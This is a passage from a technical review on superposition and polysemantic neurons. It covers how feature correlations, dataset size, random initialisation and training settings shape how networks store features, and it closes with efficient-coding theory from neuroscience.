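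When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others and held E fixed, the transition moved to a larger critical width, because the rarest features are the last to get a direction. The overall loss still fell, because common features took up more of the space and suffered less interference, which lowered the loss more than the harm to rare features raised it. Their analysis, which covers only moderately uneven frequencies, also predicts that common features have slightly shorter directions. Their trained models matched this prediction, but Liu and colleagues found that common features tended to have longer directions. The two studies used different frequency distributions and training terms, so the results may not conflict, but they show that the length of a direction is an unreliable sign of how common a feature is.

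In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study when ReLU(WᵀWf + b) can identify which features are active, given that each feature is 0 or 1. Without training any models, they prove that if the feature directions are spread evenly and no two overlap much, the readout succeeds with high probability on random inputs with up to about m/log d active features. This is almost the condition of Guo and colleagues, rearranged. If the readout has to work for every possible combination of active features, the guarantee shrinks to about √m, even for the best arrangements they analyse. The large numbers of features in superposition theory therefore depend on the worst combinations being rare in the data, which is safe to assume when features are independent but much less safe when they are correlated.

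There is little evidence from language models so far. Guo and colleagues cite a study by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. The narrow models' loss stopped improving below a critical width, which scaled as E log(d/E). Guo and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tried, using the formula in reverse to estimate the number of features in natural language from the critical width.

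## Which features occur together: correlation and the arrangement of feature directions

Most of the theory so far assumes that features occur independently, which is rarely true of images or text. A picture that contains fur probably also contains ears and eyes. Such correlations change how often two features are active at once and interfere. They also let one feature serve as evidence for another, so overlap between their directions can improve a readout instead of degrading it.

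### Correlated and anti-correlated pairs

Elhage and colleagues added the simplest kinds of correlation to their ReLU toy model. The features of a correlated set are always active on the same inputs, although their values are independent. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

The first experiments used models with two hidden dimensions. When the data had two correlated pairs of features, the two features in each pair got perpendicular directions, and each feature pointed opposite a feature from the other pair. With two anti-correlated pairs, the features in each pair pointed opposite each other. Three correlated pairs formed a hexagon with the features in each pair side by side, an arrangement that does not appear when the six features are independent. Correlated features therefore get perpendicular directions if there is room, and otherwise directions with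 a positive dot product.

A larger model represented two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. The feature directions within each set were almost perpendicular, and nearly all the overlap was between the sets. An input that activates only one set therefore causes hardly any interference, even though the layer as a whole is in superposition. If real networks arrange features the same way, methods that assume perpendicular features might work on narrow subsets of the data.

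When space is even tighter, correlated partners merge. The model stores their sum, (a + b)/√2, and loses their difference. Principal component analysis (PCA) would do the same, since it keeps the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. In the model with three pairs, no pair merged when the activation probability p was below about 0.05. One pair merged when p was between 0.05 and 0.15, and all three merged between 0.25 and 0.5. Above that, the solution was essentially PCA.

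The earlier calculation for two features in one dimension shows why correlation has this effect. Suppose that the features are equally important, that each is active with probability p, and that both are active with probability q. Opposite directions cost q/3, because they cause errors only when both features are active. Storing the sum and outputting half of it for each feature costs p/3 − q/4. Opposite directions are therefore better when

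q/p < 4/7

The ratio q/p is the probability that one feature is active given that the other is. For independent features it equals p, which gives the earlier threshold of 0.57. For features that always occur together it equals 1, and merging them produces a quarter of the loss that opposite directions would, however rare the features are. For features that never occur together, opposite directions produce no loss, so low frequency is only one way to keep the loss from this kind of sharing low.

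Correlations also make the arrangement more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares ten training runs per setting by correlating the angles between their feature directions. For six classes in two dimensions, the average agreement between runs was 0.18 with uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 with paired correlations and 0.92 with a global correlation structure. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the figures were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. Which features end up close together is therefore largely chance when inputs are uncorrelated, but mostly determined by the data when correlations are strong. Because strong correlations produce similar groupings across trained models, we can't rely on differences in those groupings to detect polysemantic neurons.

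### Interference as a useful signal

Correlations in text are more complex than those in pairs and small sets because each word is related to many others to different degrees. Prieto and colleagues therefore built the Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS) dataset, which has realistic correlations but known features. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". Each sample covers 20 consecutive records (lines or paragraphs) and has one entry per word, equal to 1 if the word appears in those records and 0 otherwise. The dataset has about 1.6 million training samples.

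They trained the ReLU toy model to reconstruct these samples from m dimensions. As before, the readout of word i combines a signal, ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ, with interference from the other active words, Iᵢ. When features are rare and independent, the interference carries no information about fᵢ, so the model can only suppress it.

The situation is different when the features' covariance matrix has low rank, meaning that all d features vary along only a few shared directions. Without the ReLU, the best weights project the data onto its top m principal components. If the rank is at most m, this projection loses nothing. Once the mean of each feature has been subtracted, the interference is then exactly

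Iᵢ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ

Interference between correlated features can be proportional to the feature being read out, in which case it supplies the part of the readout that the feature's own signal lacks. The smallest example is two features that always have the same value, stored along the same direction with weights w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2. Half of each readout comes from the feature and half from its partner, which add up to the correct value.

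The covariance of real text is only approximately low-rank, so the projection leaves some error. Part of this error appears as false readings for absent words, which the bias and the ReLU can suppress. A single model can therefore combine the projection with this suppression.

In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, merging two partner features was harmful because their values varied independently. The difference between those values had substantial variance, which PCA discarded. In text, each word has its own mixture of the shared components, so a projection can bring related words close together without making them identical.

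### Why weight decay and narrow layers favour projection

The two solutions also differ in the total size of their weights. Filtering requires a direction of length about 1 for each stored feature, so the squared weights add up to about d if all features are stored. For a projection onto m dimensions, they add up to exactly m. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sum is about 50 times larger for filtering. Weight decay penalises this sum directly, so it favours projection, especially in narrow layers.

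The same argument applies to independent features, whose principal components are the features themselves, so projection keeps m of them and drops the rest. Liu and colleagues saw something close to this under strong weight decay. With correlated features, the same total of squared weights can instead be spread over all d words.

Prieto and colleagues first tested the idea on 12 artificial features with cyclic correlations, so that each "month" tended to occur with its neighbours. Without the ReLU, the weights reflected this circular structure at every width below 12 dimensions, but with the ReLU they did so only below six. From six to ten dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, the typical filtering solution. At 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension and the weights no longer reflected the circular structure.

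### Months, Beatles and Roman numerals

In the models trained on Wikipedia text, a layer with 200 dimensions grouped words into clusters by meaning, such as sports, verbs and names. Independent features would not form such clusters. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them.

In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order. PCA on the month entries of the raw data gives the same circle, because January occurs more often with February and December than with August. The directions for seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were exactly perpendicular. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. They use the term non-linear superposition when only a non-linear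 decoder can recover a feature well enough.

Neither the circle nor the R² proves that interference contributes much to reading the months. PCA on 12 directions finds the pattern in their overlaps even if the overlaps are tiny, and a linear decoder also succeeds when features barely share dimensions. The definition of superposition requires only nonzero overlaps, which nearly any trained network will have.

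The word "Beatles" is better evidence, because the model hardly restored it when it was the only active word in the input. On real samples, however, "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had R² values above 0.5. Interference from other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the validation samples containing it. The figure was the same for "Christmas", and for "mbar", a unit of air pressure, it was 100%. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU kept its output low.

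The drawback is that a word's readout partly reflects its context. The network reconstructs "Christmas" much more weakly when it appears in an unusual passage. Prieto and colleagues found clusters by meaning even among poorly stored words (those with an R² below 0.3), so a meaningful arrangement does not show that a network represents the individual features accurately.

With 800 dimensions and a recovery threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. More than half of the vocabulary was in neither group. The overlap condition is weak, so some of the 522 may each have had a nearly dedicated dimension.

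Structure faded as layers became wider, but not for all words at once. The months lost their overlaps first, while the Roman numerals, which are rarer, still formed an ordered arrangement. Longer samples strengthened the structure. They contained more active words, but fewer principal components explained 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the model's output. Making features less sparse can therefore make projection more useful, if it also strengthens the correlations between them.

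Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters, and a circle of weekdays, in a model trained on general web text. They also found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, the architecture of most language models, but they trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, which is nearly the same as the bag-of-words task. They do not have a full mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates, and their main experiments use the same matrix to store and read features.

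### Helpful overlaps inside a sparse autoencoder

Other researchers have looked for such overlaps in the activations of real language models. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental interference, which arises only because features have to share space, from structural interference, which reflects a relationship between them. Cosine similarity between two feature directions can't distinguish these kinds of interference because it doesn't measure how the features are used.

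Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that includes this information. For two latents of a sparse autoencoder, it is the overlap of their directions multiplied by how often both are active and by the average product of their strengths when they are. The result is positive if the two contributions reinforce each other and negative if they partly cancel.

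They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. In the most constrained kind, the encoder and decoder shared weights, all directions had length 1 and there was no bias. Overlap across the whole dictionary grew during training, but overlap between latents that were active together shrank. When the encoder had its own weights, latents that were often active together tended to keep positive overlaps. Positive and negative interactions together then amounted to 40–50% of the squared size of the reconstruction, and the net effect was positive, at 15–25%.

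Interactions between co-active latents are therefore large, but "positive" refers only to their sign, not to whether the overlap made the reconstruction more accurate, as it did for "Beatles". The result also changed with the autoencoder's design although the language model stayed the same, so it is weak evidence of how Pythia itself arranges its features.

### Circles and maps that a task creates

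Circles also appear when inputs are uncorrelated, as in the well-known case of modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add pairs of numbers modulo 113. Each pair appeared only once in the data, so no number occurred more often with one partner than with another, but the network still arranged the numbers in circles.

To explain this, they distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature indicates whether something is there, such as the word "cat". A value-coding feature is a quantity that can be read linearly from the activations, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. If a network stores the cosine and sine of an angle as two value-coding features, plotting one against the other gives a circle, even without superposition or correlation between inputs.

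The second example was a network that learned the compass direction between pairs of the 1,000 largest US cities. A linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. In both networks, the researchers then removed either the value-coding directions or everything else.

| Part of the embedding kept | City directions, accuracy | Modular addition, accuracy |
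|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except the value-coding directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The value-coding directions made up less than a tenth of the dimensions but carried most of what each network needed for its task. The circle and the map therefore came from the computation that the training labels required. This limits what we can infer about data from geometry. A circle of months may reflect which months occur together, help a model calculate with dates, or both. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches actual co-occurrences, but they leave harder cases in real models to future work.

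### Deriving the geometry from co-occurrence counts

For words, there is now a theory that predicts these shapes in detail. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur together. The relevant matrix is approximately

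Mᵢⱼ = log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

An entry in the matrix is positive if two words occur together more often than by chance. Earlier work had shown that the embeddings consist of the matrix's top eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue.

The next step is a symmetry. In Wikipedia, how strongly two months are associated depends almost entirely on the time between them, so March and May are related in about the same way as August and October. Each row of the month part of M is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of every such matrix are sines and cosines. A month at angle t in the year therefore gets the coordinates

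a₁ cos t, a₁ sin t, a₂ cos 2t, a₂ sin 2t, …

If the association falls off exponentially with time, as it roughly does in the data, the amplitudes a₁, a₂, … decrease. The first two coordinates give the circle, and the later ones add the ripples that researchers had seen in three-dimensional plots. Historical years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve. For US states, the leading components vary slowly across the map. These predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models well, although the proofs cover only the embeddings.

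Modell and Rubin-Delanchy (2025) treat the geometry more abstractly in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They show how the cosine similarity of two representations can encode the distance between the corresponding values of a continuous feature, measured along the curve or surface where those values lie.

The circle of months can arise from the months' associations with other seasonal words alone. Karkada and colleagues deleted all associations between months from a matrix of 25,000 words, then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, apart from the ambiguous "May". Other words still distinguished the months by season. For example, "ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. The deletion had little effect because it changed only 144 entries, while the eigenvalues that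 represent the seasons grow with the number of seasonal words.

Karkada and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which analogies also survived the removal of every sentence containing both words of a pair. Deleting texts that mention two concepts together is therefore unlikely to separate their directions, as long as both concepts occur with the same other words.

The theory does not cover the effects of context. In a language model, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, which a fixed table of word pairs cannot explain.

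### Changing which numbers occur with which words

A more direct test is to change the co-occurrences in the training text and retrain the model. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, did this for numbers, training language models with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text. They studied the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each a single token.

They looked for periodic structure in two ways. A Fourier transform along the number line shows whether the embeddings contain patterns that repeat every two, five or ten numbers. A linear probe shows whether the last digit of a number can be read from its embedding. The probe's score, Cohen's kappa, is 0 at chance and 100 for perfect classification.

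| Change to the training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per sequence | 77.2 |
| Sequences cut to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most one number per sequence | 45.0 |
| Sequences cut to two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those of another sequence | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random one, with overall frequencies unchanged | Chance |

The Fourier patterns were almost the same in all of these models, including the last one. The overall frequencies of numbers, which are themselves periodic, are enough to produce them. Whether the last digit was readable depended on which words and other numbers each number occurred with, and each kind of co-occurrence contributed. The Fourier patterns require the average embeddings of different last digits to differ, but numbers with the same last digit can still be so scattered that the groups overlap.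 Since only the text changed between models, the differences in how readable the last digit was are strong evidence that co-occurrence shapes the geometry of a language model.

But co-occurrence alone was not enough. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, performed at chance on the unchanged text, even though its Fourier patterns were stronger than the transformer's. It learned the structure after residual connections, which let information skip layers, were added. Changing the optimiser also lowered the transformer's score from 85.4 to 72.1.

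Fu and colleagues found the same representation in transformers trained only to add numbers of up to nine digits. A probe could read the last digit from their embeddings almost perfectly. These numbers span several tokens, so each output token requires a sum modulo 1,000. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the task no longer required modular arithmetic, and the probe stayed near chance. The same structure can therefore come from co-occurrences in text or from a task that requires modular arithmetic, which supports the warning of Prieto and colleagues about inferring one from the other.

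### Does the geometry depend on limited space?

Prieto and colleagues connect meaningful geometry with narrow layers and weight decay. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, dispute that such pressures are necessary. They trained transformers to memorise graphs (networks of nodes joined by edges) by naming a neighbour of a given node. In their main example, many separate paths start from one central node.

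The first and last nodes of a path ended up closer to each other than to the nodes of other paths, although the two never occurred together in training. The task did not require this, since a model could solve it with a lookup table that gives each node an arbitrary direction and stores the edges elsewhere. In graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with some additional training on complete paths, models could predict the first node of an unfamiliar path given its last node, in some cases with 100% accuracy.

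Noroozizadeh and colleagues then tested the obvious explanations.

- Lack of space does not explain the geometry. When they froze the embeddings in small models, the same architecture learned the lookup table.
- Regularisation is not required either. The geometry still appeared in wide models without weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off units during training).
- The lookup table is not harder to find. On small graphs, it formed within two training steps, while the geometry took about 100.

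Their own explanation comes from a simpler two-layer model, in which ordinary training gradually emphasises the top eigenvectors of the graph. These capture the graph's large-scale structure, much as the top eigenvectors of M capture the seasons. They acknowledge in their title that it is still unclear why transformers do the same.

The disagreement with Prieto and colleagues may come mostly from the difference in training task. An autoencoder has to reconstruct each word, so with enough dimensions it would ideally give every word its own, and any geometry results from compression. A model that predicts neighbouring nodes or words is trained to capture co-occurrence, however many dimensions it has. Shi and colleagues also stress that the effect of correlation depends on the training objective.

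If this is right, the fading of structure in wider autoencoders is a poor guide to language models. Fu and colleagues could read the last digit almost perfectly from the embeddings of models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, which supports the same conclusion. But larger models probably store more features too, so the result does not separate the effect of width from that of crowding.

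## Dataset size and chance: polysemantic neurons that the data do not require

Feature statistics determine which arrangements of features give a low loss. Experiments on toy models between 2022 and 2024 showed that the finite training sample, the random starting weights, and settings such as the learning rate can each change how a network stores features, even if the underlying data distribution stays the same.

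### Storing examples instead of features

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy models on an unlimited supply of new examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the same ReLU model on a fixed set of T examples. Each of the 10,000 features was active with probability 0.001, so an example contained about ten active features. They rescaled every example to length 1. The model had two hidden dimensions, which made the results easy to plot. Each of the 50,000 training updates used all T examples.

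To find out what the model stored, they applied the capacity formula to examples as well as features. If example i produces the hidden vector hᵢ, its dimensionality is

‖hᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (hᵢ · hⱼ)², summing over all training examples

For T examples spaced evenly around a circle, this is 2/T each.

With small training sets, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. The model had put the examples in superposition. With large training sets, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon and the model largely ignored the rest. With intermediate sizes, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear shape.

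Two dimensions can hold this many examples because of the ReLU. Suppose no two examples share an active feature. If the input is example i, its hidden vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other corner of the polygon, so a negative bias can remove every contribution except that of example i. Neighbouring corners get closer as T grows, so the hidden vectors must lengthen roughly in proportion to T. In the experiment, however, any two examples have about a 1% chance of sharing an active feature, so at T = 700 a typical example overlaps with about seven others.

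Henighan and colleagues trained models on four random training sets of each size and averaged their loss on new data. This test loss peaked at the transition from storing examples to storing features. This pattern, in which more data or a larger model raises test loss before lowering it, is called double descent. In models with four hidden dimensions, longer training made the peak higher, and strong weight decay removed it.

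The transition has been reproduced, but at different dataset sizes. In the original models, the polygons broke down at about 700 examples and features became dominant at about 5,000. Adam Jermyn replicated the experiment and found the same three stages, but with boundaries at about 100 and 20,000 examples. Neither he nor the original researchers could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn also found double descent, using a tenth as many features and several other changes to the set-up.

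### How often a feature or an example must occur

Jermyn then tested two explanations for when features take over. One was that weight decay limits the length of the hidden vectors, so the model runs out of room for examples. But changing the weight decay did not move the transition. The other was that a feature has to occur several times, in different combinations, before the model can separate it from the features around it. This fitted better. At very different levels of sparsity, models learned features once each feature had occurred about ten times, which requires

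T ≈ 10/p

For p = 0.001, this gives 10,000 examples. The rule was less exact in models with more hidden dimensions. These experiments used equally common features. If the rule also holds when frequencies differ, a dataset could be large enough for its common features but too small for its rare ones.

Repeating an example can also make a model store it. Storing a feature helps on the pT examples that contain it, while storing a whole example helps with all of its roughly pd active features on each of its R copies. Because p cancels out, storing the example helps more when R exceeds T/d, up to a constant factor. Jermyn's models approximately followed R = 0.4T/d when T/d was large, but needed more copies than that when T/d was small. In one model with 30,000 examples, an example that occurred five times replaced one of the five features in the pentagon. When more than five examples were repeated,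 they replaced all five features.

### Memorisation in larger networks

Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the original experiment, applied a related measure to a small network that classified handwritten digits. A few training images had almost 100 times the dimensionality of typical ones, and they tended to be odd-looking outliers. Olah was tempted to call them memorised but thought the evidence was far from conclusive.

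Göring, London and colleagues (2025) later reported less encouraging results in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*. They trained four-layer networks on an artificial task with either correct or shuffled labels. A network can only memorise shuffled labels, but the dimensionality of the examples did not distinguish the two cases. Feature dimensionality did differ in the first layer when there were 20,000 examples, but rescaling the network's output could also change it greatly. Neither measure therefore reliably detects memorisation in an ordinary network.

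Language models seem to go through a similar transition. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that GPT-style models could store about 3.64 bits of random data per parameter, and that double descent began when the dataset exceeded this capacity. On real text, the models memorised until they reached capacity and then began to learn reusable patterns. This resembles the explanation that Jermyn's weight decay test counted against, so the two transitions may not have the same cause. Double descent is also uncommon in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models or vision transformers.

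Repetition also works differently in language models. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) followed memorised sequences through the training of the Pythia models. Updates from other training data and from weight decay worked against heavily duplicated sequences more than against rare ones, so repetition may mainly prevent forgetting. Some of Jermyn's toy models similarly memorised a repeated example and later forgot it. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), larger models needed fewer presentations to memorise a random sequence, and the largest could do it after one, so a fixed threshold like 0.4T/d is unlikely to apply to language models. None of these results shows that language models store memorised text in superposition.

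### Chance collisions when neurons are plentiful

Neurons can also become polysemantic because of chance at the start of training. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied models with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have had its own neuron. Some neurons still ended up representing two features.

*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, explains how this happens. The model is the ReLU toy model without biases, and each training example contains exactly one active feature. The loss includes an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, like the sparsity penalty of a sparse autoencoder. If we ignore interference from other features, training changes the weight of feature i on neuron k at a rate proportional to

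(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) wᵢₖ − λ sign(wᵢₖ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term increases large weights faster than small ones until the feature direction has a length of about 1. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with equal force. Weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. This threshold rises as the direction gets longer, until only one weight is left. It is usually the one that happened to be largest at the start.

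Two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If both weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the features form an opposite pair, which costs nothing because they never occur together, so nothing in training separates them. Half of all collisions are of this harmless kind, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is

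d(d − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ d²/(4m)

The researchers trained models with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the results followed this formula well. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in the narrowest model and 4 in the widest. The expected number falls below one only when a model has more than d²/4 neurons, or 16,384 in this case. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) similarly assumes at least d² neurons in its proof that every feature can start with its own neuron in a sparse autoencoder.

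Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can cause the same problem as the L1 penalty. Shi and colleagues suggest showing that a layer holds more features than it has neurons by counting the features one can recover from it.

The result may depend heavily on the assumption that features never occur together. One commenter on the preliminary report predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features were active independently and often enough, because sharing a neuron would then raise the loss. One of the researchers replied that most unrelated features in real data very rarely occur together, but agreed that this would be good to test. If the commenter is right, the data help to determine which of these collisions survive, although they do not cause them.

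### Equal loss, different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found much larger differences between models that performed equally well. They used a fixed random matrix to compress 512 features, each active on one input in 64, into 64 numbers. They then trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover the features. They measured each neuron's response to each feature alone, and called the neuron monosemantic if its strongest response made up more than 99.9% of the total.

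Models trained with different learning rates all reached the same loss. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and five had two.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, and the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all biases near −1. No neuron fires at first, so the network cannot learn until weight decay has moved the biases closer to zero. These models became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with a similar loss. Each still had 65 polysemantic neurons, one more than the number of inputs, and these neurons mainly made a simple linear adjustment to the output.

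An L1 penalty on the activations also made these models more monosemantic. This is consistent with Lecomte and colleagues' results, because without the penalty every neuron in their model would respond to every feature to some extent. The penalty gives most features their own neuron, but it also makes chance collisions between features permanent.

The loss almost stopped improving at about one neuron per feature, but adding neurons beyond that kept increasing the number of monosemantic ones. Their share of all neurons peaked at about one neuron per feature, although longer training might have changed this. When the feature frequencies followed a power law, the largest models continued to gain monosemantic neurons after the loss had levelled off. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that these models were still learning the rarest features, which hardly affect the loss.

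The more monosemantic models had a lower loss, rather than an equal one, when the network had to output the absolute values of the features. A negative starting bias worked only with a high learning rate or slower weight decay.

The frequency of the features still mattered. Monosemantic neurons almost disappeared when an average input had about 128 active features, twice the number of inputs to the network. They also became less common when features were extremely rare, but this was largely a side effect of the training schedule. The models learned rare features so slowly that most of the negative bias had decayed by then. Slowing the decay restored many of the monosemantic neurons, so a researcher who had varied only the frequency would probably have attributed their loss to the data.

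### Differences between runs of large models

In large networks, individual neurons vary greatly between training runs. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five independently trained GPT-2 Small models. After 300,000 training steps, only 5.7% of neurons had a close counterpart in another model, or between 2.4% and 11.3% depending on how strict the criterion was. Switching off these neurons changed the models' predictions much more than switching off all the others.

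The amount of polysemanticity may vary less, because two models could mix different features to the same extent. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in four runs of a small language model. An average over many neurons may therefore be much more stable than any single neuron.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched neurons between different models with up to 30 billion parameters. The number of matched neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, going from 40,000 neurons to 2 million gives about ten times as many matched neurons, but their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

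The matched neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the rest did not. This could explain why *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) found that randomly chosen neurons become less monosemantic as language models grow, since most of them would be unmatched. The result also fits the toy models of Jermyn and colleagues, in which adding neurons increased the number of monosemantic neurons but not necessarily their share. But Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity indirectly, for example by whether a neuron's output weights favour a small set of tokens, and larger models probably also represent more features.

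### Testing whether a change of data made the difference

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) treats a new random seed as the smallest change one can make to a training run, so it is a natural baseline for larger changes such as new data. The collision model can suggest how many seeds an experiment might need. With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, it predicts an average of 16 polysemantic neurons, with a standard deviation of about 4. The difference between the counts from two runs on identical data would then have a standard deviation of nearly 6. Averaging over ten seeds per dataset reduces this to below 2. Real networks may vary more or less, so researchers have to measure the spread. If the training set is a small sample, they should also vary the sample, as Henighan and colleagues did.

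Extra seeds do not correct for other differences between the two conditions. In the experiment with extremely rare features, more seeds would only have made the misleading result look more certain. A matched control should have the same architecture, number of updates and training schedule, and preferably the same set of starting weights. Removing duplicates from a dataset also makes it smaller, so a fair control would remove the same number of examples at random. If one dataset is slower to learn, the models are worth comparing both after the same number of steps and at the same loss.

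The measurement has to stay fixed too. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) ranked neurons by how polysemantic they looked from their top image patches. The ranking based on 50 patches correlated at only 0.42 with the one based on 40, and at about 0.21 with the one based on 10. For language models, both networks should also process the same text, to avoid the confound from ambiguous words that Ait Hou and Hwa measured. Sparse autoencoders add another source of chance. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found on artificial data that an autoencoder's own random seed can substantially affect how well it learns known concepts.

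## Efficient coding: how sensory neurons reflect the statistics of their inputs

Neuroscientists were studying how input statistics shape neurons decades before the first toy models of superposition. Their best-known theory is efficient coding, the hypothesis that sensory neurons carry as much information about natural inputs as their limits allow. Sparse autoencoders grew out of this work. Researchers have also raised animals on altered visual input to test directly whether changing the data changes the neurons.

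### A response curve that matches the input

Natural images are highly redundant. For example, two pixels a fixed distance apart tend to have similar brightness (*Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*). In 1959, Horace Barlow argued that the retina removes such redundancy so that a limited number of nerve fibres can carry more new information. In 1961, he extended the argument to sensory relays throughout the nervous system (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026, *Binary Sparse Codes*).

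The simplest case is one neuron that signals one quantity, such as contrast. Suppose contrast s produces the response g(s), which can rise only from zero to some maximum, with a small and constant amount of noise. Where the curve is steep, similar contrasts give clearly different responses. But the total rise is fixed, so a steeper curve in one place means a flatter one elsewhere. If p(s) is the probability density of contrasts, the neuron transmits the most information when the average of log g′(s) is as large as possible, which requires

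g′(s) ∝ p(s)

The best response curve is therefore the cumulative distribution of the contrasts, which makes the neuron use all its response levels equally often. In 1981, Simon Laughlin measured the contrasts in natural scenes and compared their cumulative distribution with the response curve of large monopolar cells, which receive signals from the photoreceptors in a fly's eye. The two curves matched closely.

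The prediction also depends on what the neuron is supposed to optimise. If the goal is a small mean squared error when estimating s from the response, the same calculation gives g′(s) ∝ p(s)^(1/3). A contrast that is eight times more common then gets only twice the slope instead of eight times. *Bayesian efficient coding* generalises the theory to any loss that depends on the uncertainty left after the response. As with importance in the toy models, the best code depends on the loss as well as the input statistics.

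### Decorrelation and noise in the retina

Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich extended Barlow's argument to noisy signals from many receptors in papers of 1990 and 1992. Two neighbouring photoreceptors are enough to show the effect of noise. Let their signals x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The sum and the difference of the signals, each divided by √2, are uncorrelated and have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. Without noise, an efficient code shrinks the sum and amplifies the difference until both have the same variance. In terms of the original receptors, one of the two outputs is then

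1.94x₁ − 1.22x₂

and the other is its mirror image. One receptor excites the output neuron and its neighbour inhibits it. This is a small version of the centre-surround receptive fields found in the retina (a neuron's receptive field is the region and pattern of input that it responds to).

In dim light, the receptors are noisier. If each has independent noise of variance 1, the difference contains ten times as much noise as signal, and amplifying it would mostly transmit noise. One remedy is to take the sum and the difference and multiply each by the fraction of its variance that is signal before equalising them. The output becomes about 0.38x₁ + 0.09x₂, so the neuron averages its inputs instead of contrasting them. Atick and Redlich's optimal filter also shifts from decorrelating its inputs when noise is low to smoothing them when noise is high. According to Ramos and colleagues, real retinal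 receptive fields change with the light level in the same way.

However, if the outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, they remain so after any rotation. A theory based only on correlations between pairs of inputs therefore cannot explain why a neuron should respond to one particular feature instead of a mixture.

### Sparse coding of natural images

Natural images also contain structure that pairwise correlations miss, such as edges. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used this structure in their sparse coding model of 1996 and 1997. The model describes an image patch x as a weighted sum of patterns, x ≈ Dz, where each column of D is a pattern and z says how strongly each pattern is present. In its now standard form, the model minimises

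‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

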